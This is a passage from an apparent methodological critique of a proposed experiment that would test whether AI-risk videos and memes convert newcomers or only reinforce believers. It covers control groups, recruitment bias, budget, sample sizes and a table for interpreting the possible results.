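The plan's strength is that it would measure comprehension, whereas the estimates of viewer-minutes relied on the evaluator's judgement of it. Watching people discuss a film could also reveal misunderstandings that a questionnaire would miss, so the plan would be a useful pilot for writing the questions in a larger trial.

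The proposed test could not show that videos change minds because it includes no control group, no random assignment and no follow-up weeks later. The proposal also doesn't explain how the organisers would find newcomers. If a campus AI safety group recruited the audience, the result could have the same problem as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, whose respondents were already worried when they arrived. Even if the organisers used half of the 80 people as a control group, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 29 percentage points or more. People who watch and talk together also influence one another, which reduces the effective sample size.

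The student hoped to link YouTube statistics, such as how often people click on a video, to real curiosity. But participants would earn $40 an hour to sit in a room where the video is already playing, so they would never decide whether to click on it.

The watch parties account for $11,000 of the budget. Wilson's pilot paid about $126 for 80 online participants, so the same money would pay for about 7,000. That is enough for a basic test of memes with a control group and a baseline measurement, but not for a test of a long film, since Wilson's participants spent only about three minutes each. No results from the watch parties appear to be public, so it is unclear whether they took place.

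### What different results would mean

Researchers should publish how they would interpret each possible result before they collect any data. Otherwise, with so many groups and questions, supporters and critics of memes could both find results that support their view. Every change in the table is relative to people in the same audience who saw unrelated content.

| Newcomers | Believers | Interpretation |
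|---|---|---|
| More think extinction is a real danger, and still do after a month | No change | Conversion |
| No change | Surer, more attached to the group or more willing to act | Reinforcement |
| More think extinction is a real danger, and still do after a month | Surer, more attached to the group or more willing to act | Both |
| No change | No change | Neither, if the trial was large enough |

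A trial would need to ask believers more questions than newcomers, because someone who already rates the danger at 95 out of 100 can hardly go higher. If it measured only belief, it could miss reinforcement altogether. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected a similar limit in their own data. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people initially fairly opposed to a policy and 3.7 points among those initially fairly favourable, perhaps partly because the favourable group had less room to move.

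A clear result for newcomers and an unclear one for believers does not prove that the two audiences differ. To show that memes move one audience three points more than the other, researchers would need about 8,700 people in each group, twice as many as for the basic comparison.

Some results would not match any of the rows exactly. If newcomers became more worried but explained the danger wrongly, the memes would have persuaded them of a different idea. If the change vanished within a month, it would matter only to a campaign that wanted signatures the same day. If memes persuaded newcomers who had to look at them, but hardly any newcomers chose them in the free-choice half, the problem would be distribution. A meme page would then do better to pay to show its memes to strangers than to write funnier jokes for its followers.
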